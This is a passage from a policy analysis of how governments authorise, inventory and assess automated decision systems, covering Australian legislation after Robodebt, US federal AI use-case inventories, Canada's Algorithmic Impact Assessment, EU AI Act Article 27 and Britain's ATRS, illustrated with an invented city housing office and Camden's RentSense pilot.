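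Meanwhile Parliament authorised more automation. In August, *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported that a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disabilities, had passed. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the bill allowed computers to make "evaluative determinations", defined to include exercising a discretion or forming a state of mind. A statute can thus assign to a computer the mental process that the majority looked for in *Pintarich*. In June, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) had objected that the bill required guidance on automated decisions without fixing in law what that guidance must say, and that it removed the usual internal review by a more senior officer.

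On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to set one standard for the federal government. The Medical Republic reports that the bill would implement both of the Royal Commission's recommendations. Her *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) states that agencies would have to tell people when automation had determined an outcome, and that the Commonwealth Ombudsman would oversee a public register of automated systems. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) also lists mandatory human oversight and the power to override the system for high-risk decisions.

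The policy paper behind the bill, *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), sets out what such a law might make agencies record. It proposes a risk assessment before an agency starts using a system, and a human accountable for how each high-risk system works. Agencies would publish details of each system, including its weights (the numbers that determine how much each factor counts) and the results of tests before launch. The paper allows some exceptions, such as when publication would help people game the system. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards. The parliamentary tracking page *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (OPAX, 2026) lists no progress after the day the bill was introduced.

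### One general law or separate authorisations

The best argument for a general law is that a person's protection should not depend on which Act an agency uses. Parliament can now give one group of applicants notice and a human override and give another group neither. Fixes also come late and are narrow. By July 2026, a Senate inquiry had heard of 834 requests for internal review of results from the aged-care tool that assessors could not override. Chaney complains that the eventual fix applies only in aged care and only to "clearly incorrect" results. Common definitions would also make it much easier for one auditor to check every agency, or for one register to list every arrangement.

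Separate authorisation has an advantage, though. When Parliament must approve each use, it can consider the difference between calculating a payment from a formula and judging whether someone is a fit and proper person to hold a licence. Senate committees already ask whether a proposed provision would automate judgement or discretion. A general law that let agencies automate any decision would remove that check. The Attorney-General's Department notes that a very broad law would also impose costs for little benefit if it covered official actions that do not directly affect anyone's rights.

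The two can work together. The November 2025 drafting note described a planned framework in which a separate Act or legislative instrument would trigger a standard set of provisions, as already happens with federal regulators' investigation and enforcement powers. Chaney's bill seems to take a similar approach. According to OPAX's machine-written summary, it regulates automation that other laws authorise and grants no new power to automate. This looks like the better design, provided that Parliament names the decisions in the Act itself rather than leaving the choice to a minister's later instrument. Parliament would also need to revisit the 46 existing Acts, because a framework that applies only when another law triggers it could leave the oldest and barest provisions unchanged.

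Robodebt was unlawful because of income averaging. Social security law had provided for automated decisions since 2001, years before the scheme began, so better authority to automate would not have made Robodebt lawful. Of the measures in Recommendation 17.1, releasing business rules comes closest to addressing the problem, because it would have let outside lawyers check the averaging method before the department used it on hundreds of thousands of people.

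## Deciding which systems go on the list

A law can authorise automated decisions without anyone knowing how many programs make them. To find out, an organisation has to compile an inventory, which takes six steps:

1. A central office defines what counts, including whether an entry stands for a piece of software or for one use of it.
2. It asks every unit what it has.
3. It merges entries that describe the same thing.
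4. It gives each entry an identifier that stays the same when the name changes.
5. It classifies the entries by risk.
6. It repeats the exercise, usually once a year.

Listing a system creates extra work for the unit that reports it, and much more if the system is classed as high-risk, so units have a reason to interpret the definitions narrowly.

### Banks and their models

Banks kept inventories of their models well before governments began listing their AI. These models turn data into estimates, such as the likely losses on a set of loans, and a bad one can lose a bank a lot of money. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that asked banks to list all models in use, in development or recently retired (text at FDIC, 2024). It said that each line of business could keep its own list, but one party should maintain a list for the whole firm.

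An entry gave the model's purpose, its actual or expected use, any restrictions, the sources of its inputs, the people responsible for developing and validating it, and how long the bank expected it to remain valid. If a variation of a model needed its own validation, the bank listed it separately, with a cross-reference. Internal auditors were supposed to check that the inventory was accurate and complete.

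The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators on 17 April, replaced SR 11-7 and is much looser. It describes a model inventory as "common industry practice", and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. It doesn't cover simple arithmetic or most rule-based software. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, because they are new and changing quickly, and expects banks to work out suitable controls for them. A bank could therefore follow the guidance and have no inventory entry for an agent that handles customers' complaints.

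British supervisors ask for more. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. It remains in force, with minor changes set out in the Authority's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026). These banks should keep complete and accurate information on their models, including decommissioned ones, and compare each model's intended use with its actual use. That comparison could identify a model that staff adopted for advice but now follow without thinking. Banks should also consider applying the same controls to complex decision rules that matter to the business but do not qualify as models.

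### What US agencies have to report

The US federal government began its AI inventory with an executive order in December 2020, and Congress later required it in the Advancing American AI Act. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, issues the instructions. Under OMB's current memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), each agency's chief AI officer maintains its inventory. The agency must update the inventory at least once a year and publish a version of it.

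Each entry is a "use case", a specific situation in which an agency uses AI or plans to, so one product can appear many times. Microsoft's Copilot accounts for 102 entries in the 2025 list, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Listing use cases shows what an agency has delegated better than listing products would, because the same software can summarise reports in one office and screen applicants in another.

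OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells agencies to include AI that a supplier built and AI embedded in other software, and to include a use when they are unsure. This helps only where staff recognise a tool as AI.

The exclusions are large. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not take part, and other agencies leave out national security systems. Basic and applied research is also exempt, unless it is meant to develop an AI application for the agency, already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or has an approved path into the agency's operations.

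OMB's definition of AI also leaves out systems that follow only rules written by people. Robodebt averaged incomes using such rules, so a similar scheme would not have to appear on the list. A reader who wants to know which decisions are automated, with or without AI, would need another list.

OMB considers it infeasible to require an entry for every AI feature in a commercial product, but the law does not allow agencies to omit such features altogether. OMB has therefore named twenty common uses, including drafting documents, transcribing meetings, sorting email, generating code and unlocking a phone by face. An agency confirms each use that applies to it only once, no matter how many offices share it. A high-impact use still needs its own entry.

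This keeps the main list readable, but it hides how widely staff use these tools. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes OMB official Eric Ueland as saying that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Such a deployment can appear as just a few lines on the consolidated list. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* helps a little by including estimated licence counts for each category.

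A full entry covers the problem the agency wants to solve, the expected benefits, the system's outputs, the date it went into operation, the supplier and the data behind it. These fields briefly record the reason for using the system and part of what the agency delegated to it. OMB's inventory has no field for the official who approved the use, the version of the software or the limits on what the system may do. For a high-impact use, an official must sign the impact assessment to accept the risk, but the inventory records only whether the agency has completed the assessment.

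Agencies can withhold an entry from the public where the law allows it, for example under the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. OMB expressly forbids withholding an entry to avoid embarrassment or to hide inefficiency or violations of the law.

### Why the total grew by both 105 and 69 per cent

The 2025 list contains 3,611 uses, and agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact. Veterans Affairs has 215 of these, almost half.

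Many of the 3,611 uses were not in operation. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a recount of OMB's file, found 1,040 deployed uses, 440 pilots, 1,479 uses still in development or procurement and 314 retired ones. That leaves 338 with no stage given. Quoting 3,611 as the number of AI systems the government runs therefore overstates the total by a factor of more than two, even with the pilots included.

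Government Executive reported that the total had risen by 105 per cent in a year. The think tank Brookings, in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), put the rise at 69 per cent. Both calculations are correct, but they start from different totals for 2024:

| Date of the 2024 total | Agencies | Uses | Rights- or safety-impacting | Rise in all uses to 3,611 |
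|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2024 | 37 | 1,757 | 227 | 105% |
| 23 January 2025 | 41 | 2,133 | 351 | 69% |

The earlier total comes from OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) as it stood one day after agencies' submissions were due. By late January, OMB (2025) had added the missing entries from the departments of Justice, Transportation and Education and the National Credit Union Administration. These entries account for all 376 extra uses, and Justice alone accounts for all 124 of the extra risky ones. The 69 per cent figure is better because the 105 per cent figure counts late submissions as growth.

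Even 69 per cent overstates the growth in agencies' use of AI. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither its strategy nor its use of AI had changed much. The agency had begun to include research and development uses it had previously left out, partly because reporting requirements had changed. Without NASA in either year, the total rose by about 51 per cent. NASA's new entries also made science the most common category in the whole inventory.

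The Department of Energy had a similar experience in 2023, when its list grew because, it said, the rules on what counted as research had become clearer. The list shrank in 2024, then grew to 340 entries in 2025, more than four times as many as the year before.

Officials have sometimes treated the number of reported uses as the number of actual uses. In January 2025, *AI in Action*, by the federal chief information officer, stated that agencies had "more than doubled their AI use in the last year" (Martorana, 2025), based on a comparison of two years' lists. Some of that growth was probably real. To measure how much, an analyst would have to follow the same entries over time and check their start dates, so that a use that began in 2021 but first appeared in 2025 does not count as new.

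### Following an entry from year to year

OMB asks agencies to give each AI use an ID and never to reuse it, even after the original use has ended. But agencies are allowed to delete the ID column from the public version of their lists, and OMB left the IDs out of the combined lists for 2023 and 2024. Some agencies don't maintain IDs at all.

Brookings had to match the 2024 and 2025 lists by agency and name. It found matches for more than 1,000 of the 2,133 entries in the 2024 list. Agencies had flagged 351 of the 2024 uses as affecting rights or safety, and 144 of those had no match. Agencies may have renamed, withheld or stopped reporting them, and an outsider cannot tell which.

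FedScoop noted, for example, that the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image-analysis service, appeared in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's list for 2024. The Department of Justice (2025) withheld some information from the 2024 list because it was sensitive for law enforcement, but it favoured releasing entries in part over leaving them out. If the Rekognition entry had a permanent ID and a status, readers could at least see whether the FBI had reported that the use had ended.

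An ID for each use would also connect the inventory to an organisation's other records. If the housing office renames its sorting agent "Tenant Service Assistant", the ID lets an auditor find the original approval and the older logs. The office needs the version number as well. Banks following SR 11-7 captured some version changes by giving variations of a model separate, cross-referenced entries.

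### "Significantly influence" and "principal basis"

Most of the obligations come with the label "high-impact". An agency must test such a use before deployment, complete an impact assessment and get an independent review. It must also monitor the results, train the operators, and give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. However, a chief AI officer can waive individual requirements in writing, and a limited pilot can be exempt.

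In 2024, under the Biden administration, agencies had to detail AI uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting rights or safety, according to Brookings. The Trump administration's test is whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as health, safety, and access to housing, credit and government services.

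When a program scores benefit applications for a caseworker, the score significantly influences the outcome if it changes how the caseworker reads the file. Whether the score is also a principal basis for the outcome depends on how much weight the caseworker gives it, which the agency may never have measured.

The word "a" in "a principal basis" matters because a decision can have several principal bases, so the caseworker's judgement and the program's score could both qualify. Brookings, however, reports both the test and the agencies' reasons in terms of "the principal basis". An official who reads the test that way can exempt almost any tool whose output a person also considers. OMB tried to prevent this by stating that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but it also added a footnote confirming that AI can be part of a sensitive process without being a principal basis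 for the decision.

OMB presumes that some purposes are high-impact, including decisions on benefits, access to public housing, fraud detection and the identification of criminal suspects. To rebut the presumption, an official must document the reasons in writing for the chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary. The 2025 list has 110 entries that were presumed high-impact but found not to be. The presumption covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of these areas. This wording weakens the presumption, because it leaves open whether a given system plays that role, and an agency can avoid the presumption by denying that its system does.

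Under the new wording, 175 of the 207 flagged uses that Brookings could match became high-impact, and 32 lost their special status. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including machine learning that helps triage threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the downgrades, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight previously unflagged uses became high-impact, including some in health care billing and diagnosis.

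These figures cannot show what happened to the 144 flagged uses without a match, or how agencies would have classified their new uses under the older wording. The share of risky uses in the whole inventory fell from 16.5 to 12.3 per cent, partly because of NASA's research entries. Without NASA, it fell from 16.6 to 13.9 per cent.

Timing is another reason for caution. FedScoop found that several agencies changed their lists around the April deadline, and that some removed the high-impact label. Those agencies may have corrected a mistake after a closer look, but they also had an incentive to remove the label, because a use without it no longer had to meet the requirements.

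OMB wants a narrow test so that safeguards match the expected risk and requirements stay at the minimum needed for trustworthy use. This reasoning has some merit. Almost anything in a case file influences the outcome a little, and an agency that must run independent reviews of its document search tool has fewer people to review the program that flags fraud. If agencies label too many systems, the label also stops being useful for identifying which ones need scrutiny.

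Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote about the 2025 list for Brookings, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, objected that it was hard to apply because high-impact AI usually informs a person who then decides, and it can be very difficult to tell from outside, or even from inside, whether the output was a principal basis for the decision. She thought that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, and that the current wording may confuse some officials and give others a loophole.

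So far the narrower test has not produced fuller records of the uses that remain. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on safeguards. AI Analytics found that only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses had an established appeal process and 317 had nothing stated, but its count includes pilots and unfinished projects, for which agencies do not yet have to fill in those fields. A blank field also does not prove that the agency skipped the work. Friedler noticed that Veterans Affairs had published more about its safeguards in 2024 than in 2025, but said it might still be applying them.

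Friedler's question seems better for deciding what an inventory should record, because a unit can answer it without studying how its staff think. The narrower test is defensible for deciding which uses need the most expensive safeguards, if the agency has evidence such as how often officials depart from the AI's output. OMB could serve both purposes by adding a field for whether the AI informs, recommends or decides, and letting agencies choose more than one answer.

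### The housing office under both tests

The invented city housing office's agents are a good test of the wording of OMB's rules, though the rules do not bind the office. Suppose a repair, such as fixing a broken boiler, can affect a tenant's health or safety.

| Task | Controls or significantly influences the outcome? | A principal basis for it? |
|---|---|---|
| The sorting agent approves a repair up to 500 euros | Yes | Yes |
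| It recommends a dearer repair to a clerk | Almost certainly | Depends on how the clerk decides |
| It puts requests in order of urgency | Yes | Open to argument |
| The ordering agent picks a contractor from the city's list | Probably not, for the tenant | Probably not |

For more expensive repairs, the office would have to look at how the clerk works. A clerk who telephones the tenant, studies the photographs and often disagrees with the recommendation is making an independent decision. If the clerk receives forty recommendations a day and changes one a week, the recommendation is in practice a principal basis for the decision. The office can tell these cases apart only if it records both what the agent recommended and what the clerk decided.

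The queue is the hardest case. A tenant writes that the radiators are "a bit cold", and the agent places the request near the bottom. Nobody has refused anything, so the office could argue that no decision was made, but an elderly tenant may spend a week in January without heating. OMB's memorandum does recognise that AI can create risk by working in the background or silently declining to act. Under the older wording, the office would have struggled to argue that no decision was made.

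The result also depends on how the office divides its entries. If it lists the whole arrangement as a single use called "handling repair requests", that use is high-impact under either test because the agent approves small repairs alone. If the office makes four entries, it could label only one of them high-impact. It might even file the queue under managing "internal service or help desk tickets", one of OMB's twenty common uses. That would be a mistake, since tenants are not staff, but the queue would then appear on the consolidated list only as part of a shared line.

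## Recording the reasons in an impact assessment

Few delegation records contain reasons. The US federal inventory has a field for the problem an agency wants to solve, but none for why the agency chose software over another remedy. So the impact assessment is often the only document in which an organisation has to explain why it automated a decision.

### What a useful reason contains

A recorded reason is useful if someone who was not present for the decision can later check whether it still holds. That person needs to know what the problem was, which alternatives the organisation considered, what gain it expected, and what conditions would make the reason no longer apply.

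The invented housing office recorded only that tenants waited eleven days on average for a first reply. This is a poor measure of an AI agent's usefulness, because software can answer a message within seconds, so the wait would vanish on the first day even if nobody repaired a boiler any sooner. A better entry would contain only claims that a new head of housing could check. It would state, again with invented figures, that urgent repairs took nine days in 2025 and that the office tried to hire two more clerks but could not fill the posts. It would add that the office expects the agent to cut the repair time to four days by December 2026, and that clerks will take the sorting back if it does not.

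The part of an impact assessment that says when the project should end is probably the one teams omit most often, since few people who propose a project want to write that down. Without it, an office can keep running a system for years after clearing the backlog it was introduced to handle.

### Canada's twelve questions

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the final results before putting an automated decision system into production. The directive covers software that assists officials or replaces them, whether it uses simple rules or machine learning, so a scheme like Robodebt would have needed an assessment.

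At first, departments could tick a motive for automating, such as lower costs, without explaining why they needed automation to achieve it. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, who worked on the policy at the Secretariat, criticised this gap. They thought some institutions had adopted AI because it was popular and not because they had a clear need for it. They proposed questions about reasons, and their review led to an update of the directive and the questionnaire in April 2023, according to the Secretariat's *Third Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Departments have to answer the questions, but no answer counts as wrong, because the three decided against a binding test of when automation is justified. They thought general criteria would be hard to define and apply consistently.

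The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains twelve main questions on reasons. Three of the four parts of a useful reason are there:

- For the problem, the department ticks its motives from a list and describes its clients' needs and how it identified them.
- On alternatives, it states whether it considered a process without automation and, if so, why it preferred automation. A department that answers "no" does not have to explain why not. It also describes what would happen if it did not deploy the system.
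- For the expected gain, it gives its present targets, its present performance against them, and the change it expects.

None of the twelve questions is about when the reason would stop applying. The closest is about how the department will limit the system to the needs it has identified. One of the listed motives, "use innovative approaches", is hardly a reason, and it encourages the habit that Bitar and colleagues had criticised.

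Elsewhere in the questionnaire, the department names the senior official responsible for the programme and explains whether the project needs new legal authority. It also states whether the audit trail will identify the authorised decision-maker and the system version behind each decision. An assessment can therefore help answer several of the seven questions for a full record, although a promise to log the version doesn't supply the version number.

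### From answers to an impact level

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total, which are added up to give the raw impact score. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation, data checks and audit trails, and produce the mitigation score.

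The tool combines the two into a current score. If R is the raw impact score and M the mitigation score, then:

- current score = R, if M is below 61.6 (80 per cent of 77)
- current score = 0.85 × R, if M is 61.6 or more

The current score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level, which determines the department's duties. The table gives the main differences in duties between levels under the directive's 2023 text, which the Secretariat has since amended.

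| Level | Percentage | Outside review | Who may decide | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25 | None | The system alone | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50 | One expert | The system alone | None |
| III, high | 51–75 | One expert | A human makes the final decision | Head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100 | Two experts | A human makes the final decision | Treasury Board |

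From Level II upwards, the department must also tell people in advance that it uses automation and explain each refusal to the person concerned. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points to a further difficulty with the two highest levels, arguing that an institution deploying AI agents needs a way to apply the directive's conditions to the agents' work.

The text boxes do not affect the score in the completed assessments, so a department gets the same score whether its reasons are precise or empty. Staff who do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This denies the department credit for safeguards it cannot confirm, but it also keeps the score low on questions about risk. A department that knows little about a supplier's product can therefore end up with a lower impact level than one that has studied it.

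Outside experts could catch such errors. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells them to first check the answers and confirm the level, and to go no further until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. But Level I systems don't need peer review, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I misses the check most likely to reveal the mistake.

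### Scoring the housing office

The housing office's repair system shows how much can depend on a few points, although the office is not a Canadian federal department. The scores below are invented totals for each area.

| Risk area | Maximum | Housing office (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 10 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 52 | 27 |
| Data | 55 | 28 |
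| Raw impact score | 169 | 88 |

Suppose the office scores 60 of the 77 points for mitigation, or 78 per cent, so it gets no deduction. Its current score stays at 88, or 52 per cent of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III. A human must then make every final decision, and the agent loses its authority to approve repairs up to 500 euros.

The office now promises to log each time a clerk overrides the agent and to record which version of the agent handled each request. If these promises are worth three points, the mitigation score rises to 63, or 82 per cent. The current score then falls to 0.85 × 88 = 74.8, or 44 per cent, and the system drops to Level II, so the agent may again approve repairs alone.

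The deduction sensibly gives project teams a reason to build good records, and the new logs would help the office find mistakes, but they would not make a mistake less serious for a tenant without heating. The threshold is also too sharp, since 61 points earn no deduction and 62 earn all of it. It would be safer to base the requirement for a human decision on the raw score and let strong safeguards relax only the other duties.

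### What Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union will require a different document, a fundamental rights impact assessment, under Article 27 of its AI Act. Certain deployers (organisations that use an AI system under their own authority) will have to carry out this assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty falls mainly on public bodies and private providers of public services, but it also covers companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance. It is due to start in December 2027 for the uses in Annex III.

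| | Canada's assessment | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Clients' needs and the motives for automating | The process in which the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose |
| Alternatives | Whether the department considered any, and why it preferred automation | Nothing |
| Expected gain | Present performance and expected change | Nothing |
| Time limits | No end date or condition for stopping | How long and how often the deployer intends to use the system |
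| People at risk | Mostly ratings, with written explanations | The groups likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them |
| If something goes wrong | Ways to challenge a decision, and a fallback without automation | Measures to take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints |

Deployers must also describe how people will oversee the system. It is doubtful whether sorting repair requests would count as high-risk. If it did, the housing office could complete the assessment by describing the repairs desk, its elderly tenants, the danger of giving a request too low a priority and the complaints process, without mentioning the eleven-day wait.

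Article 27 covers who might be harmed better than it covers why the organisation delegated. Some of the missing reasons may be in another document, because EU data protection law requires an assessment of necessity and proportionality when processing personal data is likely to pose a high risk. But that assessment concerns the use of the data, and an office can have good reasons to process tenants' messages without having good reasons to let an AI agent decide on them.

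The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems, and must update the information if it changes. Public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database. In Canada, the public should be able to read the completed questionnaire.

### What departments have written

Canadian departments had published only five assessments when Bitar and colleagues wrote their review. The directive applied only to systems that departments had developed or bought since April 2020, and some departments may not have known about it. Departments have published more since, including one in March 2026 for a virtual assistant that helps pay staff (Government of Canada, *GC HR and Pay*, 2026). For comparison, *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counts 409 systems in the federal AI register, but not all of these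 make or support the kind of decision that the directive covers.

The reasons vary widely in quality. For one system, the immigration department (IRCC, 2023) cited more efficient use of resources, help with "the growing volume of applications" and better processing times. These reasons could apply to almost any software project in a busy office, and nobody could later use them to show that the project had failed.

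Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* is much more specific. The department wanted an AI assistant for the staff who resolve problems with federal employees' pay. It had found in consultations with these staff that the time they spent looking up information was a main obstacle. It limited the first use to one type of case more than 365 days old, and reported that the assistant had so far cut the time staff spent on each such case by 22 per cent on average. A later auditor could compare that figure with results from the full system, and could see whether the department had started using the assistant on new cases.

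The same document is weak on alternatives. The department ticked "yes" to having considered a process without automation, but explained only that existing manual work could not keep pace with the backlog. It did not compare the assistant with hiring more staff or simplifying the pay rules. Some of its ratings are also hard to accept. It rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", although the decisions concern employees' pay. It rated the effect on health and well-being as moderate, but the only reason it gave was a benefit to the staff using the tool, who would have less repetitive work.

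The department chose these ratings itself, and they feed into the score. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, counts Canada's process among the governance tools that rely on self-assessment. The assistant had a raw score of 54. Its mitigation score of 38 earned the deduction under an older version of the questionnaire, which brought the current score down to 46, at Level II. The threshold for the deduction is now 61.6 points, so readers can compare scores from different versions only if they also know which questions staff answered and how many points each was worth.

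The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises departments to complete the questionnaire with a team from several disciplines. That seems sensible because a programmer may know how the model works but not what happens to an employee who goes unpaid for a month.

It is harder to tell whether departments keep their assessments up to date. They must review them on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also calls for a new assessment after a significant modification. On the Open Government Portal, the record for the pay assistant dates from April 2024 and was last changed in March 2025. Public Services and Procurement Canada wrote more than one version of that assessment, but had already ticked the same three motives in the first. The portal's dates alone are weak evidence that an assessment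 was updated. Two unrelated records from different departments changed on consecutive days in November 2024, which may reflect routine work on the catalogue rather than new answers.

There is even less evidence that assessments change or stop projects. Bitar and colleagues report no project that a department abandoned because of its assessment. Any such cases would be mostly invisible from outside, because departments don't have to publish an assessment until just before a system goes into production. A team that completes one at the design stage and then drops the project doesn't have to publish it. The Secretariat could make these cases visible by publishing a yearly count of the projects that departments changed or dropped after the first assessment, with the reasons.

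### Reasons written after the decision

Sceptics can object that an impact assessment records a justification rather than a reason, because the organisation has already decided to automate. The Canadian procedure partly supports this objection. Departments should complete the first assessment at the start of the design phase, but the form already has spaces for a project title and an identifier from the department's IT plan. They complete it again shortly before launch and should publish this second version, so the public may never see what the team thought before it had built anything.

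Bitar and colleagues found that some departments' assessments appeared only after the system was in use. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a backlog of Employment Insurance claims, the project description states that a machine learning model "has been used" to sort them. Staff may have written an earlier version before they ran the model, but this version doesn't show whether they recorded their reasons first.

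A dated, published reason is useful even if it was an afterthought, because others can hold the organisation to it. If the pay department started using its assistant to decide which employees to investigate, anyone could use the assessment to show that this was never the stated purpose. Bitar and colleagues expected the recorded purpose and scope to help courts judge whether an institution had respected people's procedural rights. The directive also requires departments to publish information on how well each system meets its programme's objectives, which outsiders can compare with the expected gain.

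This reply is convincing only if the recorded reasons are specific. Nobody can hold a department to "more efficient use of resources", since any later use of the system would fit. The department also has to keep old versions available, because a team that can quietly replace its reasons can make them match whatever the system now does. Somebody also has to compare the recorded reasons with how the system is used. When Bitar and colleagues wrote, the Secretariat had never taken disciplinary action under the directive.

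Officials may also answer falsely. Canadian departments must state whether a project needs new legal authority, and why. The officials behind Robodebt faced much the same question in March 2015 and told Cabinet, in effect, that the scheme needed none. A Canadian-style form would not have stopped them from giving that answer again, but they would have had to justify it in a document that outside lawyers could read before the first debt notice went out. That would have been much harder to do without mentioning income averaging.

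## What register entries say and leave out

An impact assessment covers one project at length. Entries in an algorithm register are shorter and all follow the same form, so the questions on that form largely determine what outsiders can learn. Britain's form is long and includes questions about reasons as well as technical facts.

### The British template

British public bodies use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which the government published as a voluntary form in November 2021 and made mandatory for central government in February 2024. The form has two tiers, both open to everyone. In the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021), Tier 1 is a single sheet in plain language for the general public, and Tier 2 has eight more sheets for journalists, researchers and other specialists.

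A department must publish a record for any tool that has "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect" or that interacts directly with the public. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record even for a tool that only scores or sorts cases while an official makes every decision. The British test is therefore much wider than the American one of "a principal basis".

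The same software can be in or out of scope depending on its use. Text recognition needs a record when it reads paper applications for a government service, because it may misread some people's handwriting and harm their chances, but not when it digitises an archive. A civil servant's use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings is also out of scope.

The policy defines an algorithmic tool as one that uses "complex algorithms", so a department could argue that a calculation as simple as Robodebt's needs no record. In practice, the register includes simpler software too. About a tenth of its tools classify cases by fixed rules, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), which compares the British and Chinese registers.

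A department decides what to withhold by imagining that someone has requested the full record under the Freedom of Information Act. It may leave out whatever it could refuse to release, such as details that would help people evade a fraud check. The policy recommends giving a vaguer answer rather than none. If a department does withhold a whole field, the policy recommends writing "EXEMPT" there and giving the reason. It also warns against claiming commercial secrecy too freely, since companies that sell such tools to public bodies should expect this much openness.

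Tier 2 covers much of what a delegation record needs:

- On ownership, it asks for the team, the job title of the "senior responsible owner", and any supplier's name and role.
- On reasons, it asks for the tool's purpose, the expected benefit, the previous process and the alternatives considered.
- On people, it asks how the tool fits into the decision, what staff see, how they review the output, what training they get and how someone can appeal.
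- On technology, it asks for the project's phase, each model's version and performance, and the data.
- On risks, it asks for impact assessments with their dates, and for each risk the measure against it.

The official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), gives examples of good answers for an invented council that allocates about 3,000 secondary-school places a year. The council used to do this with spreadsheets that depended on one employee's knowledge, and it decided against keeping them because that person might leave. It expects the algorithm to save four weeks' work for five people. A later reader could check both points. The example does not show who decided to adopt the algorithm. A director approves the allocation each year, but that is a separate decision.

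A team that has gathered the information needs three to five hours to write a record. Central staff then check that the language is clear and every applicable field is complete, but they do not vouch for the tool. Pi and colleagues point out that no law backs the requirement and departments face no formal penalty for ignoring it. Departments do face some pressure when they seek approval for certain high-risk spending, because they must explain how they are meeting the requirement. Answering "no" does not lead to automatic rejection, however (*Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, 2025).

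### Camden's rent-arrears software

In January 2025 the London borough of Camden published a record for software that does a job similar to that of the invented housing office's sorting agent. The mandate does not cover councils, so Camden published the record voluntarily. Camden Council's *RentSense* describes a pilot of a Mobysoft product that analyses tenants' rent payments. Every week the software gives each housing officer a list of tenants in arrears to contact, with a reason for each, such as "Arrangement Broken".

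| Question | Camden's answer | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| What | The software ranks cases and recommends contact; officers decide | Nothing important |
| Who | The Head of Leaseholder Services and Housing Income is the responsible owner | Who approved the pilot, when, and on what authority |
| Which system | RentSense, by Mobysoft | The version, which is "Unknown (supplier did not share)" |
| Scope | Council tenants aged 18 or over; read-only access to rent accounts; six months | Start and end dates, the number of tenants, the arrears thresholds |
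| Reason | Arrears of nearly £18 million, and no effective way to prioritise cases | A target, and any alternative other than existing software or a rival product |
| What it has done | No answer | Any results |
| Way back | The council will decide after the pilot, and its older housing system stays in use | Who would end the pilot, and on what results |

Camden admits in the record that it could not find out how the algorithm weighs the payment data, because Mobysoft treats this as its intellectual property. The council therefore planned to test for bias by comparing the recommended tenants with equality data that Mobysoft never receives. A tenants' association that might not otherwise have known about the test can read the record and ask for the results.

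The only performance figure comes from the supplier, which puts accuracy at "typically 95%+" without defining a correct prediction. Suppose 95 tenants in 100 pay on time. A program that predicts everyone will pay would be right 95 per cent of the time and find none of the five who fall behind. Officers would learn more from knowing how many tenants on the list needed contact and how many tenants in difficulty were not on it.

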